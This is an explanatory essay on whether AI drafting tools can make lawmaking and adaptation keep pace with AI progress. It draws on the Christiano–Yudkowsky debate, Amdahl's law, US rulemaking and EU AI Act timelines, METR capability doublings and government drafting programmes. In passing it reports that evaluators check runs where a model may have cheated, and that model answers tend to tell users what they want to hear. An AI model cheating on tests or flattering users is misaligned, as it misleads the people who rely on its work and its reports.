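# Whether AI tools can speed up governance and adaptation as fast as AI itself

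## The argument that a uniform speedup changes nothing

Laws, public institutions and schools usually take years to change, while artificial intelligence (AI) improves from month to month. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of how this difference in pace can undermine a policy. Under some current rules, how much risk management an AI model needs depends on how much computing power was used to train it. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by using more computing power while the model works on an answer, and a threshold based on training can miss these gains.

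Faster AI progress seems to leave society further behind, unless governance and adaptation speed up too. Adaptation here means the changes in skills, organisations, rules and habits by which a society adjusts to a new technology. AI may speed up both of these slow processes, since it can help people draft laws, analyse policy, teach and advise officials. If they speed up as much as AI does, they keep pace with it, and rapid progress is just ordinary progress in less time. The argument therefore depends on whether AI tools can speed them up that much.

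The reply depends on the idea of a uniform speedup, in which every process runs faster by the same factor, so events keep their order and relative timing. As an invented example, suppose a legislature takes four years to pass a law on AI and a new generation of AI models comes out every year. Four generations appear before the law passes. If both processes run ten times faster, the law takes about five months and a new generation arrives roughly every five weeks, so the count is still four. Only calendar time, measured in days and months, has shrunk. If AI speeds up tenfold but the legislature doesn't speed up at all, forty generations appear before the law passes. Lawmaking is then a lagging process, one that speeds up less than AI capabilities do.

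The worry about lagging processes is older than today's AI. The futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler called the problem "desynchronization". Fortune's *Accelerating to the future* (2013) quotes an email in which they described businesses and families as changing much faster than education, politics and law.

### Christiano's essays on progress

The idea that a uniform speedup would change nothing important comes from a debate over whether progress in general is good for the long-run future. In *How useful is "Progress"?*, an essay on the blog Rational Altruist, Paul Christiano (2013) argued that faster progress changes how soon humanity reaches its destination but not what that destination is, so someone who is in no hurry gains little from it.

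Readers found the essay hard to follow, and Christiano restated the point in the comments under *Link blog on effective altruism*, a forum post that introduced the blog. He divided the effect of any action into a part parallel to progress, which pushes the world further along the path it was already taking, and a part orthogonal to progress, which moves the world off that path. He argued that the orthogonal part will typically matter much more to someone who cares about the whole of the future and does not mind when its good things come.

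*Taxonomy of change*, a companion piece by Christiano (2013), sorts a year's events into kinds, including disasters, the consumption of natural resources, political change, and technological, economic and philosophical progress. It assumes that the year's events are neutral overall. Since some of them, such as disasters and resource depletion, are plainly bad, the rest must be good on balance. Speeding up only the good kinds would therefore help, even though speeding up the whole year would not.

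Christiano (2014) argued in *On progress and prosperity* that people create almost all the dangers that could permanently change human affairs, so faster technology speeds up the dangers almost as much as the means of coping with them. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would make the nineteenth century much more pleasant to live in, but afterwards all the same things would happen a hundred years earlier. Christiano added that the argument did not depend on AI and would have worked equally well in 1500.

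However, "changes nothing" is slightly too strong. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what would happen if "the entire internal clock of civilisation" moved forward by one year. The effect depends on how humanity ends. If the end has a fixed date, as it would if the sun burned out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the final one, which may be far better. If humanity causes its own end, say through a weapon that it now invents a year earlier, the end also comes a year earlier, and the new future is the old one with a year missing. So speeding up everything people do is only approximately neutral, and the approximation fails wherever something other than human activity sets the date.

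### The exchange of 2013

In the June 2013 LessWrong post *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asked the related question of whether slower growth would improve the odds of "Friendly AI" (FAI), roughly an AI whose goals remain compatible with human welfare. He still thought economic growth was an enormous good in ordinary circumstances, but he doubted that it was good in a race between friendly and unfriendly AI. In his view, Friendly AI needs serial work, in which each insight builds on the one before, while unfriendly AI parallelises better because many teams can work side by side and combine their results. Growth "speeds up time", as he put it, and so brings the deadline closer for the kind of research that extra people help least. He would have preferred a default deadline of 2055 to one of 2035.

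Christiano objected in the comments that the argument needed five separate claims to all be true, and he put the probability of that below 1%. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough supposed prerequisites, and that the same trick would have made the moon landing look improbable.

The present debate goes back to Christiano's next comment, where he wrote that "Speeding up everything is neutral". He argued that what matters is the difference between the things that growth speeds up and the things it does not. He thought this difference favoured growth, because ageing, disease and natural disasters carry on at their old pace, and wars, accidents and the depletion of resources speed up less than one for one, while the things people are trying to do mostly get the full benefit. When Yudkowsky asked for examples, Christiano's list included education, better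 methods of discourse, and collective decision-making and governance. He therefore expected growth to speed up the same activities that writers on AI now tend to treat as slow.

His reasoning about education shows how this could be so. If everything became 1% more efficient but people lived no longer than before, each person would get 1% more education in a lifetime, because learning would speed up and ageing would not.

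Yudkowsky asked Christiano for a concrete case, and Christiano offered one in which somebody has to decide whether to run an AI or delay, and correctly delays. Yudkowsky asked how growth would help with that. He argued that the decision has to be made when science reaches a certain level, and that a faster-growing economy gets there sooner, with relatively more parallel work and less serial work done by then, which leaves "less time for serial thought". Christiano replied that wars do not become more frequent in proportion to growth, so fewer would occur before any given technological milestone, and that each person would get more education in a lifetime. They did not settle the disagreement.

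Another participant, Wei Dai, gave a numerical example that helps locate the disagreement. In it, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and the world puts 10 units a year into the first and 1 unit a year into the second. With no economic growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If growth raises both kinds of work by 5% a year, it arrives after about 35. In either case, friendly AI has received 100 units by then, a twentieth of what it needs. Growth leaves the ratio between the two kinds of work unchanged, as the neutrality principle implies, but it also removes about 65 years in which something else might have changed that ratio. Dai allowed that growth might raise the yearly chance of such a change, though probably not by enough to make up for the lost years.

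Yudkowsky thought that a change of that kind would most likely come from the growing movement of people who shared his concerns. A commenter under the name owencb replied that the answer then depended on an elasticity, meaning how much faster the movement would grow if the economy grew a little faster. He expected it to be between zero and one, and was more confident that it was above zero than that it was below one. At an elasticity of one the movement would keep pace with the economy, and below one it would lag behind.

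Both sides reasoned from the same principle but disagreed about what fails to keep up. Christiano thought it was mostly misfortune, which made the mismatch welcome, while Yudkowsky believed it was careful thought.

### Asymmetric acceleration

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (Forethought, March 2025), extends a worry like Yudkowsky's from one research problem to all public decision-making. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their estimate rests on growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The research effort that AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing capacity for running them rises 2.5-fold and the efficiency with which they use it rises tenfold. Once AI's contribution rivals the human one,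 total research effort would grow at something like the AI rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis comes in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

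If everything sped up equally, none of this would be frightening. A president who thought, read and consulted ten times as fast would have had, from his own point of view, as much time to decide as in the original crisis. In a passage headed "Asymmetric acceleration", MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that if every historical process accelerated equally, history would follow the same course, only faster. But they deny that technological change speeds everything up equally. Human thought, conversation and learning are hard to speed up, and many social and political institutions keep rigid schedules.

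They therefore offer a second scenario, in which the century from 1925 to 2025 takes the usual hundred years and brings the same inventions, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. That is about a tenth of a normal waking day, so the ratio of human thought to technical change is the same as in the compressed decade. People have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it, and a serious blunder becomes more likely.

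The two pictures are equivalent only if nothing else about human work changes. A tool that lets an official do five hours of work in one would lengthen the waking day in the second picture, and the argument that AI tools will let governance keep up depends on the hope that they would lengthen it about tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI advisers might help significantly, but that the speed of human brains and the pace of institutional schedules would still hold back good decision-making. They doubt that even an AI far beyond human ability would dramatically shorten the years it can take to negotiate a treaty or set up a new institution. Terms of office also last for years, regardless of how fast an official's software is.

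The speedup they forecast is itself uneven. Fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, would speed up more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Some technologies would therefore lag along with the institutions, to varying degrees. A legislature might have ample time to prepare for a new class of medicines but almost none for a new way of attacking computer networks.

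### The claim in five premises

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), by contrast, argues that AI will have to be part of the solution to the problems it causes, and that it might allow better governance than human-run agencies can offer. The paper compares the present with the early twentieth century, when new technology created problems that legislatures could not handle alone and governments built administrative agencies to deal with them.

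Better governance is not necessarily faster, and a uniform speedup requires it to be much faster. The elapsed time of a process is the calendar time from its start to its end, including waiting. Compression means reducing that time while the process still serves its purpose. The claim that AI tools can compress the lagging processes as fast as AI advances rests on five premises. These premises are a reconstruction, and none of the authors above states them in this form.

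1. Most of a lagging process's elapsed time is work that AI can do.
2. The tools do that work well enough to save time overall.
3. Opponents and petitioners, who can use the same tools, do not cancel the gain.
4. Institutions can cut the remaining delays without losing what the delays are for.
5. Institutions adopt the tools about as fast as AI advances.

The first premise matters because the time a process takes can differ widely from its working time, the hours people spend on it. A bill that takes two years to become law may occupy its drafters for only a few weeks. If it spends the rest of the time waiting for a committee, a vote or a coalition partner's consent, even a perfect drafting tool would save only those few weeks. The rigid schedules that MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind impose this kind of wait.

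The claim also needs a second premise, because doing a task faster does not always save time. Software that drafts a regulation in a minute saves no time if a lawyer then spends as long finding its mistakes as she would have spent writing the text herself.

Lawmaking, unlike most work that people automate, has more than one side. A ministry that drafts twice as fast but receives ten times as many detailed objections may finish later than before. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of AI so fluent that anyone could recruit the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers. Even if people do this, the third premise can hold, as long as the tools remove more work than these people create or can handle the extra work themselves.

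The fourth premise concerns waiting rather than work. Some delays are just queues, but others give people time to learn of a proposal, object to it, or reconsider. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the extreme possibility that AI agents could produce new rules so quickly that people could not know what the law is at a given moment. This speedup would not count as compression, because law is partly meant to guide what people do, and they cannot follow a rule they have had no chance to learn.

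The fifth premise concerns the rate at which institutions adopt better AI tools. Suppose a parliament adopts a set of tools, halves the time it needs to pass a law, and then changes nothing for ten years. An AI industry that keeps accelerating will soon outpace it. To keep up, the parliament would have to continue adopting better tools as they appear. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in March 2025 that civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain could not easily use the most powerful models then open to the public. They also expected some decision-makers to be slow to use even the AI they had, because they were unfamiliar with it or did not trust it.

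A fully uniform speedup requires all five premises, so Christiano's old complaint about conjunctions applies. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true and the five were independent, the chance that all were true would be about 17%. Yudkowsky's retort also applies. The premises are not independent, since institutions have more reason to adopt tools that work better. They are also not simply true or false. AI might be able to do a third of the work in one process and nine-tenths in another, and a calculation that treats each premise as either true or false will miss most of the likely outcomes.

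### Why partial compression still matters

Suppose the premises hold only in part, so that AI becomes ten times faster but the legislature still needs four years to pass a law. Forty generations of models then appear in that time, instead of the original four. If tools cut the four years to two, the number falls to twenty. That is still far more than four, but lawmakers' understanding of the technology is only half as out of date when the law takes effect. How much a faster step shortens the whole process depends on the steps that stay slow, but any cut in the total time makes that understanding less outdated.

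Shortening one process even modestly can reverse the order of events, which a uniform speedup by definition cannot do. A safety rule that takes effect two months before the first dangerous system appears can prevent harm that the same rule could not prevent if it took effect four months after. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about useful AI in general, arguing that during very rapid change, gaining even a few months could mean that AI able to help with a problem arrives before the problem does.

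Christiano's division of an action into parallel and orthogonal parts supports the same conclusion. Speeding up AI and governance equally moves the world along its existing path, which on his account matters little, while speeding up governance relative to AI changes the path. An AI tool for legislators would therefore get most of its long-run value from its effect on the relative pace of the two, and it could have this value even if lawmaking remained slower than AI. Ord likewise distinguishes advancing all kinds of progress from what he calls differential progress, and suggests that if advancing all kinds turned out to be harmful, it might be better to boost moral or institutional progress in particular.

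Ord also notes that when only some domains advance, the ones left behind may hold back further progress in the rest. An AI company waiting for a building permit, a grid connection or a court ruling is already slowed by the institution it depends on. Speeding up that institution would therefore speed up AI somewhat too, and the gap between the two would narrow by less than the time saved.

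## Where the time goes in making a law or rule

The first premise is that most of the time it takes to make a law is spent on work that AI can do. Whether this is true depends on what happens during that time.

### Kinds of delay

Working time is the easiest part for AI to cut. It includes the hours lawyers spend drafting clauses, economists spend estimating costs and officials spend reading submissions. It grows with the volume of text and analysis.

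Queueing is the time finished work spends waiting for someone to be free. A ministry may finish a bill in March and wait until June because the three lawyers who check every bill are busy with earlier ones. A tool that helps those lawyers shortens the queue, but one that helps the ministry may lengthen it, because the ministry can then send them more bills.

A waiting period is a delay fixed by law or procedure, such as a minimum time for public comment. A 60-day comment period lasts 60 days whether the proposal has ten pages or a thousand, so only changing the procedure can shorten it.

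Bargaining can take longer than any of these. Two coalition parties may agree on every fact about a housing bill and still spend eight months arguing over which region pays. AI can suggest compromises and work out what each would cost, but a party that expects a better offer next month has a reason to hold out.

Governments also have to wait for results they can learn from. When a government tries out a new exam in fifty schools, faster analysis helps only after the pupils have sat it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

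Even the people who measure AI progress lose time in these ways. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, needs about a thousand test runs to evaluate a new model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the runs should take about a day. In practice the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because the computer systems break down, some tasks need fixing, and several people check any run in which the model may have cheated.

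The bottleneck in a process is the step that limits its overall speed. Two cases, a US federal regulation and the European Union's AI Act, give some idea of how often writing the text is the bottleneck.

### A US federal regulation

US statutes often set a goal and leave the details to a federal agency, which writes them as a regulation, or rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* describes the elaborate procedures that Congress and presidents have added to rulemaking since the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

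Estimates of how long a rule takes depend on which rules are counted and when timing starts. In 2009 GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found an average of about four years across 16 major rules, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a lower estimate from the advocacy group Public Citizen of about 2.5 years for an economically significant rule, counted from its first listing in the government's regulatory agenda. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of only 13 months, which a few "instantaneous rulemakings" pull down, and argues that long delays are a problem of particular agencies. GAO's sample was small and a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take, so 2.5 years is probably the best single figure for an important rule. All three estimates date from about 2016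 or earlier, before agencies had generative AI.

An important rule typically goes through these stages:

- **Getting started.** A rule can wait for years before an agency begins work on it. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* timed this interval separately, from an order by Congress or a safety recommendation to the moment when the Federal Aviation Administration opened a rulemaking. The length of this stage depends on priorities and staffing, and hardly at all on the volume of text.
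- **Writing the proposal.** The agency drafts the rule and the analyses that must accompany it. Officials told GAO that two long-standing laws took up the most resources: the Paperwork Reduction Act, which covers the information that agencies demand from the public, and the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which covers effects on small businesses. This stage depends heavily on text and analysis.
- **White House review.** The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant proposals, and an executive order gives it 90 days. Reviewers have to read the documents, so length matters somewhat, but other departments also use the review to bargain. Informal talks before the official clock starts can add months that the public record does not show.
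- **Public comment.** The same executive order recommends at least 60 days in most cases. The volume of text makes no difference once the agency has set the period.
- **Answering comments and revising.** Staff read the comments, reply to the main points and change the rule. This stage depends heavily on volume. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) concluded that agencies could do more to respond to comments, which would add to the work.
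- **Final review and publication.** OIRA reviews the final rule, again with a limit of 90 days. A major rule then generally takes effect no sooner than 60 days after publication.

If both reviews take the full 90 days and the comment period lasts 60, those three steps take 240 days, or about a quarter of the 2.5 years. The other three-quarters passes largely inside the agency, where staff do the writing and analysis, but where drafts also wait for approval and staff in different offices argue with each other.

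Agencies apparently do not know how much of the time it takes to make a rule is spent working on it. In a letter to the White House budget director, Congressman Towns (2009) noted GAO's finding that agencies did not track the resources a particular rule required. Without such records, nobody can measure that share directly.

Comparisons between agencies suggest that opposition and deadlines affect the pace of rulemaking more than the volume of text does. According to the Cato Institute, the median rule from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which run the main public health insurance programmes, takes just over a year. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) completed only four rules in the period studied, and these took a decade on average. Its rules almost always provoke strong resistance from industry, so it proceeds very deliberately. Medicare's yearly payment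 rules often run to more than a thousand pages, yet they go from proposal to final text within months because new payment rates must start in January.

The effect of White House review is harder to isolate. Towns cites GAO figures showing that rules took an average of about one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which did not have to submit them to that review, compared with 5.5 years at the Environmental Protection Agency and seven at the Food and Drug Administration. Officials said that outside review added time, but two 90-day reviews cannot account for a gap of four years or more, and the agencies regulate very different things. The effect of an advance notice, an extra round of consultation before the proposal, is also unclear. Public Citizen's figures show that rules that began with one took over four years on average, but Legal Planet points out that the extra step may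 cause the delay or may just be used for rules that were already contentious.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and its last rules should apply in August 2028, more than seven years later. The dates below for publication, standards and application come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, and the others are in the EU's public record.

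| Stage | Dates | Length | Does the volume of text and analysis set the length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Council (the member governments) and the Parliament settle their positions | April 2021 to June 2023 | 26 months | Partly, though much of it is bargaining |
| They negotiate a common text | June to December 2023 | 6 months | Very little |
| Legal checks, translation and final votes | December 2023 to July 2024 | 7 months | To a large extent |
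| The rules phase in, under the original plan | July 2024 to August 2027 | 37 months | No, the Act fixes the dates |
| Standards bodies write technical standards | May 2023 to October 2026, for the first one | 41 months | Partly, but committees must also agree |
| The EU amends the Act | November 2025 to May 2026 | 6 months | Very little |
| The last rules apply, after postponement | August 2028 | 12 months later than planned | No, the amended Act fixes the date |

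ChatGPT appeared during the bargaining, in November 2022, 19 months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Council and Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, so part of the delay improved the law. A faster legislature might have passed the Act in 2022 and had to start amending it the next year.

The wait for technical standards began before the Act had passed. A law of this kind states requirements in general terms, and standards spell out how a company can meet them. Companies that follow the EU's "harmonised standards" are presumed to comply. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. European Parliament Research reports that the first standard, on how AI providers manage quality, came out in October 2026, and the others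 were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models and was pointing companies to a code of practice instead.

Because so much was missing, the EU postponed the rules that depended on it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law adopted in May 2026, delayed the rules for one group of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and education, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they only gave the EU more time.

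The amendment nevertheless passed quickly. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* had criticized the Act for taking over three years to pass and predicted that it would be difficult to amend. The same EU institutions amended it in about six months, adding new prohibitions as well as new dates. The amendment was much narrower than the original Act, and the August 2026 deadline gave everyone a reason to settle, so its speed seems to have had little to do with drafting tools.

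### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing shows how much a faster step can speed up a whole process. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can be divided among them, so the rest soon dominates the running time. In its usual form, Amdahl's law is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of elapsed time that AI can shorten, s is the speedup of that share, and S is the speedup of the whole process. If the original process takes one unit of time, the part that AI cannot shorten still takes 1 − p, and the other part goes from p to p/s. S is the old total, 1, divided by the new total, (1 − p) + p/s.

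In an invented example, a law takes 24 months to make, and drafting takes 20% of that time, or 4.8 months. If an AI tool cuts drafting time by 70%, about the saving some officials have claimed, drafting takes about 1.4 months. The law then takes 20.6 months, a speedup (S) of about 1.16. If the tool drafted instantly, the law would still take 19.2 months, and S would be 1.25.

The overall speedup, S, cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the original time taken by the work that AI speeds up. Even if AI did that work instantly, a twofold speedup would need a p of at least 0.5, a fourfold speedup at least 0.75 and a tenfold speedup at least 0.9. Once drafting is quick, a better drafting tool saves almost no additional time, and the remaining gains come from raising p by using AI or changing procedures in other stages.

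The US figures give a rough upper limit for a real process. If comment and review take 240 days out of 2.5 years, p is at most about 0.74 and S at most about 3.8. To reach that limit, AI would have to eliminate every queue and argument inside the agency as well as all the writing. If only half of the agency's time were work that AI could do, S would be at most about 1.6.

For the AI Act the limit is lower still. A generous assumption is that AI could have eliminated half of the 26 months in which the Council and Parliament settled their positions, and all seven months of checks, translation and votes. That would have saved 20 of the 87 months between the proposal and August 2028, for an S of 1.3. If quicker standards had also made the final 12-month postponement unnecessary, the saving would have been 32 months and S about 1.6. These shares are guesses, but for S to reach four, AI would have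 to eliminate 65 of the 87 months, and more than 30 of the 87 are a transition period that the legislators chose.

### Lag measured in capability doublings

One way to measure how far a law lags behind AI is to count how many times AI capability doubles while the law is in progress.

METR measures AI capability by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes such a task several times faster than the person, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs.

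METR's estimates of how quickly the horizon doubles have become shorter. In March 2025 it reported a doubling about every seven months over the previous six years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a similar long-run figure of 196.5 days but only about 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at about 3.6 months. The number of doublings during the invented law above depends on which rate applies:

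| Doubling time | 24-month law | 20.6 months (drafting cut by 70%) | 19.2 months (instant drafting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (reported in 2025) | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 4.3 months (models since 2023) | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 6.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

At the latest rate, the drafting tool saves about one doubling, but the drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 adds more than three. A legislature that adopted the tool would therefore still be further behind than it was in 2025. Over 24 months, the length of task that AI can handle grows about elevenfold at the older rate and about a hundredfold at the newer one.

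To return to 3.4 doublings per law, the legislature would have to finish in a little over 12 months. By Amdahl's law, this requires AI to do at least 49% of the process instantly. The legislature would then have to shorten the process again each time the doubling time fell. Steady exponential growth would not leave governance further behind on this measure, because a process of fixed length would always span the same number of doublings.

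At METR's long-run average rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would have doubled about six times, a roughly 64-fold increase, between the Commission's proposal of the AI Act and the Act's publication.

The trend in AI time horizons is better established than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could be wrong too, and the available data could not rule this out. The number of doublings while a law is being made depends on the trend, so most of these problems affect it little.

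A doubling is harder to interpret. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale with equal units, as temperature does. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most real jobs and that horizons vary greatly between fields, although it has found similar exponential trends in other fields.

A doubling of task length also doesn't double the need for regulation. A law against discrimination in automated hiring may work as well after six doublings as before, because it applies to a decision that employers were already making. A rule on AI and biological weapons might go out of date within a single doubling if that doubling gave untrained people a dangerous skill. The number of doublings therefore measures how much the technology has changed since the drafters began, but not how much of that change matters to the law.

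### What the formula leaves out

The stages of lawmaking overlap, whereas Amdahl's law treats them as separate and sequential. The EU requested technical standards 14 months before it published the AI Act. Drafting often continues while parties bargain, since each compromise needs new wording. If a legislature drafts a clause during eight months of negotiation, writing it faster saves no elapsed time. The share p should count only the time when work that AI can do is holding up everything else, which may be well below the share of time spent drafting.

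In other cases the formula understates the benefit, because a better draft may shorten later stages. An impact analysis that anticipates the main objections could mean fewer rounds of review, and a clearer text could leave less to litigate. If better analysis also cuts two months of bargaining in the 24-month example, the total falls from 20.6 months to 18.6 and S rises to about 1.29, more than instant drafting alone could achieve. An agency like OSHA could therefore benefit far more from a tool that helped opponents settle slightly sooner than from one that wrote the rule.

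A legislature can also reduce its lag by writing laws that need less revision. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) discusses several ways to do this. Lawmakers can regulate what a technology does without naming a particular kind, keep the wording flexible, or add a sunset clause, which makes a rule expire unless they renew it. The EU meant the AI Act to last in this way, but had to add a chapter before it passed and amend it within two years of publication.

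Ojanen and colleagues also surveyed 29 European experts on AI policy in mid-2024. The experts broadly agreed that whether AI rules stay useful will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce them than on their technical details or scope. Few came from industry, and an opinion survey cannot show which laws will last. The AI Act's later history fits the experts' view, because the missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities were among the reasons for the postponement.

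Lawmakers can also let officials quickly update the parts of a law most likely to go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computing power, a threshold that newer ways of improving models can make less reliable. The Commission can change that number itself, and the Parliament and Council normally have three months to object. Such an update avoids most of the bargaining that a new law would need, so analysis takes up a larger share of the time and AI could shorten the process considerably more than it could for a new law.

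## AI drafting of laws and regulations

The second premise is that AI tools do the work well enough to save time overall. Several governments now use or test AI for drafting, and some have estimated how much time it saves, though most of these estimates are forecasts.

### How the tools work

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. It learns from an enormous body of writing that includes many laws, but it may get the current wording of a particular section wrong. Drafting tools therefore usually pair the model with a database of legal texts.

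When an official wants to change, say, the rules on lift inspections, the software first searches the database for the relevant statutes, regulations and court decisions and passes them to the model. The model then writes new wording that follows the official's instructions and fits the existing law. It can check the draft for references to repealed sections, terms with two definitions and conflicts with other laws. It can also write a plain-language explanatory note on what each clause does.

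Some tools work through a whole legal code in this way. VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm* (2025) describes Justinian, which the start-up Vulcan Technologies supplied to the US state of Virginia. Justinian collects the state's regulations, state law and federal law, and divides them into separate provisions. According to Vulcan's chief executive, thousands of AI agents then work simultaneously to identify what the state could change and draft the changes.

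Individual legislators also use ordinary chatbots. In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue interviewed Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative who had used AI to compare how other states protect the data they hold. The comparison led her to a California law, on which she based her own bill.

Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, points out that the plausibility of a model's text is only loosely related to its accuracy. Models' answers also tend to match what users want to hear, and may vary when the same question is repeated. Ascher recommends asking more than once, since disagreement between the answers can reveal uncertainty that a single confident answer would hide.

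These are the main government programmes:

| Government | Start | Job given to AI | Time saving claimed | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | April 2025 | Drafting and revising laws | "Up to 70%" | Government forecast |
| US Department of Transportation | December 2025 (demonstration) | Drafting proposed rules | A draft in 20 minutes, or 30 days from idea to White House review | Officials' forecasts |
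| Virginia | July 2025 | Finding rules to cut and drafting changes | Hours instead of months or years for a review | Experience of the official in charge |
| Albania | December 2023 | Comparing national law with EU law | No specific figure | Government plan |
| New Zealand | 2025 | First drafts of explanatory notes | No specific figure | Trial |
| United Kingdom | January 2025 | Searching and summarising existing law | No specific figure for drafting | Tool for officials |

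### The UAE's 70%

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to write new laws and revise old ones. According to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), a new cabinet unit, the Regulatory Intelligence Office, oversees the work. The UAE plans to build a database that combines laws with court judgments and information on government services, so that officials can track the laws' effects.

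News reports gave different meanings for the government's 70% figure. Telecom Review's *UAE Approves AI-Powered Legislative Ecosystem to Transform Lawmaking* described it as a reduction of up to 70% in the time needed to research, draft, evaluate and enact a law. The Financial Times wrote that AI would speed up lawmaking by 70%. The Express Tribune's *UAE becomes first country to use AI to write laws* (2025) described it as the share of lawmaking that the system would automate.

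These are very different forecasts. If lawmaking becomes 70% faster, a law takes 1/1.7 of the old time, or about 41% less. If a law takes 70% less time, lawmaking becomes about 3.3 times as fast. Automating 70% of the work might save much less time than either, because work is only part of the elapsed time. The table applies each reading to the previous section's hypothetical 24-month law, for which drafting takes 20% of the time.

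| Meaning of "70%" | Length of the law's passage | Speedup | AI capability doublings in that time (one every 3.6 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% less time | 7.2 months | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 70% faster | 14.1 months | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| AI instantly does 70% of the drafting | 20.6 months | 1.16 | 5.7 |

For a legislature that took 24 months to pass a law in 2025, about 3.4 doublings occurred in that time at the rate METR then reported. At the latest rate, the UAE would fall below that number only under the first interpretation of the forecast. The forecast figure is also a maximum ("up to"), so the average law would take longer than the table suggests even if the forecast came true.

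The system does not seem to have produced results yet. The UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi*, an account of a speech by the cabinet's secretary general, describes it as still in development. Al Hammadi said the government had already updated 90% of federal legislation in an earlier programme, so the country could revise laws on a large scale without the system. A government white paper is more cautious than the headlines, putting "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

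If the forecast comes true, other countries may not be able to match the speedup. The UAE's Federal National Council can advise on laws but not block them, so bargaining probably takes up a smaller share of lawmaking time there than in a parliament with coalition parties. If so, faster drafting would shorten the whole process more in the UAE.

### The US plan to draft rules with Gemini

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) writes safety rules for aircraft, trains, road vehicles and pipelines. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the department planned to draft rules with its own version of Google's Gemini model. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted staff to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. He thought this was possible because Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft.

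More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could handle 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter took a topic from the audience and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document that puts a planned rule before the public. But it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

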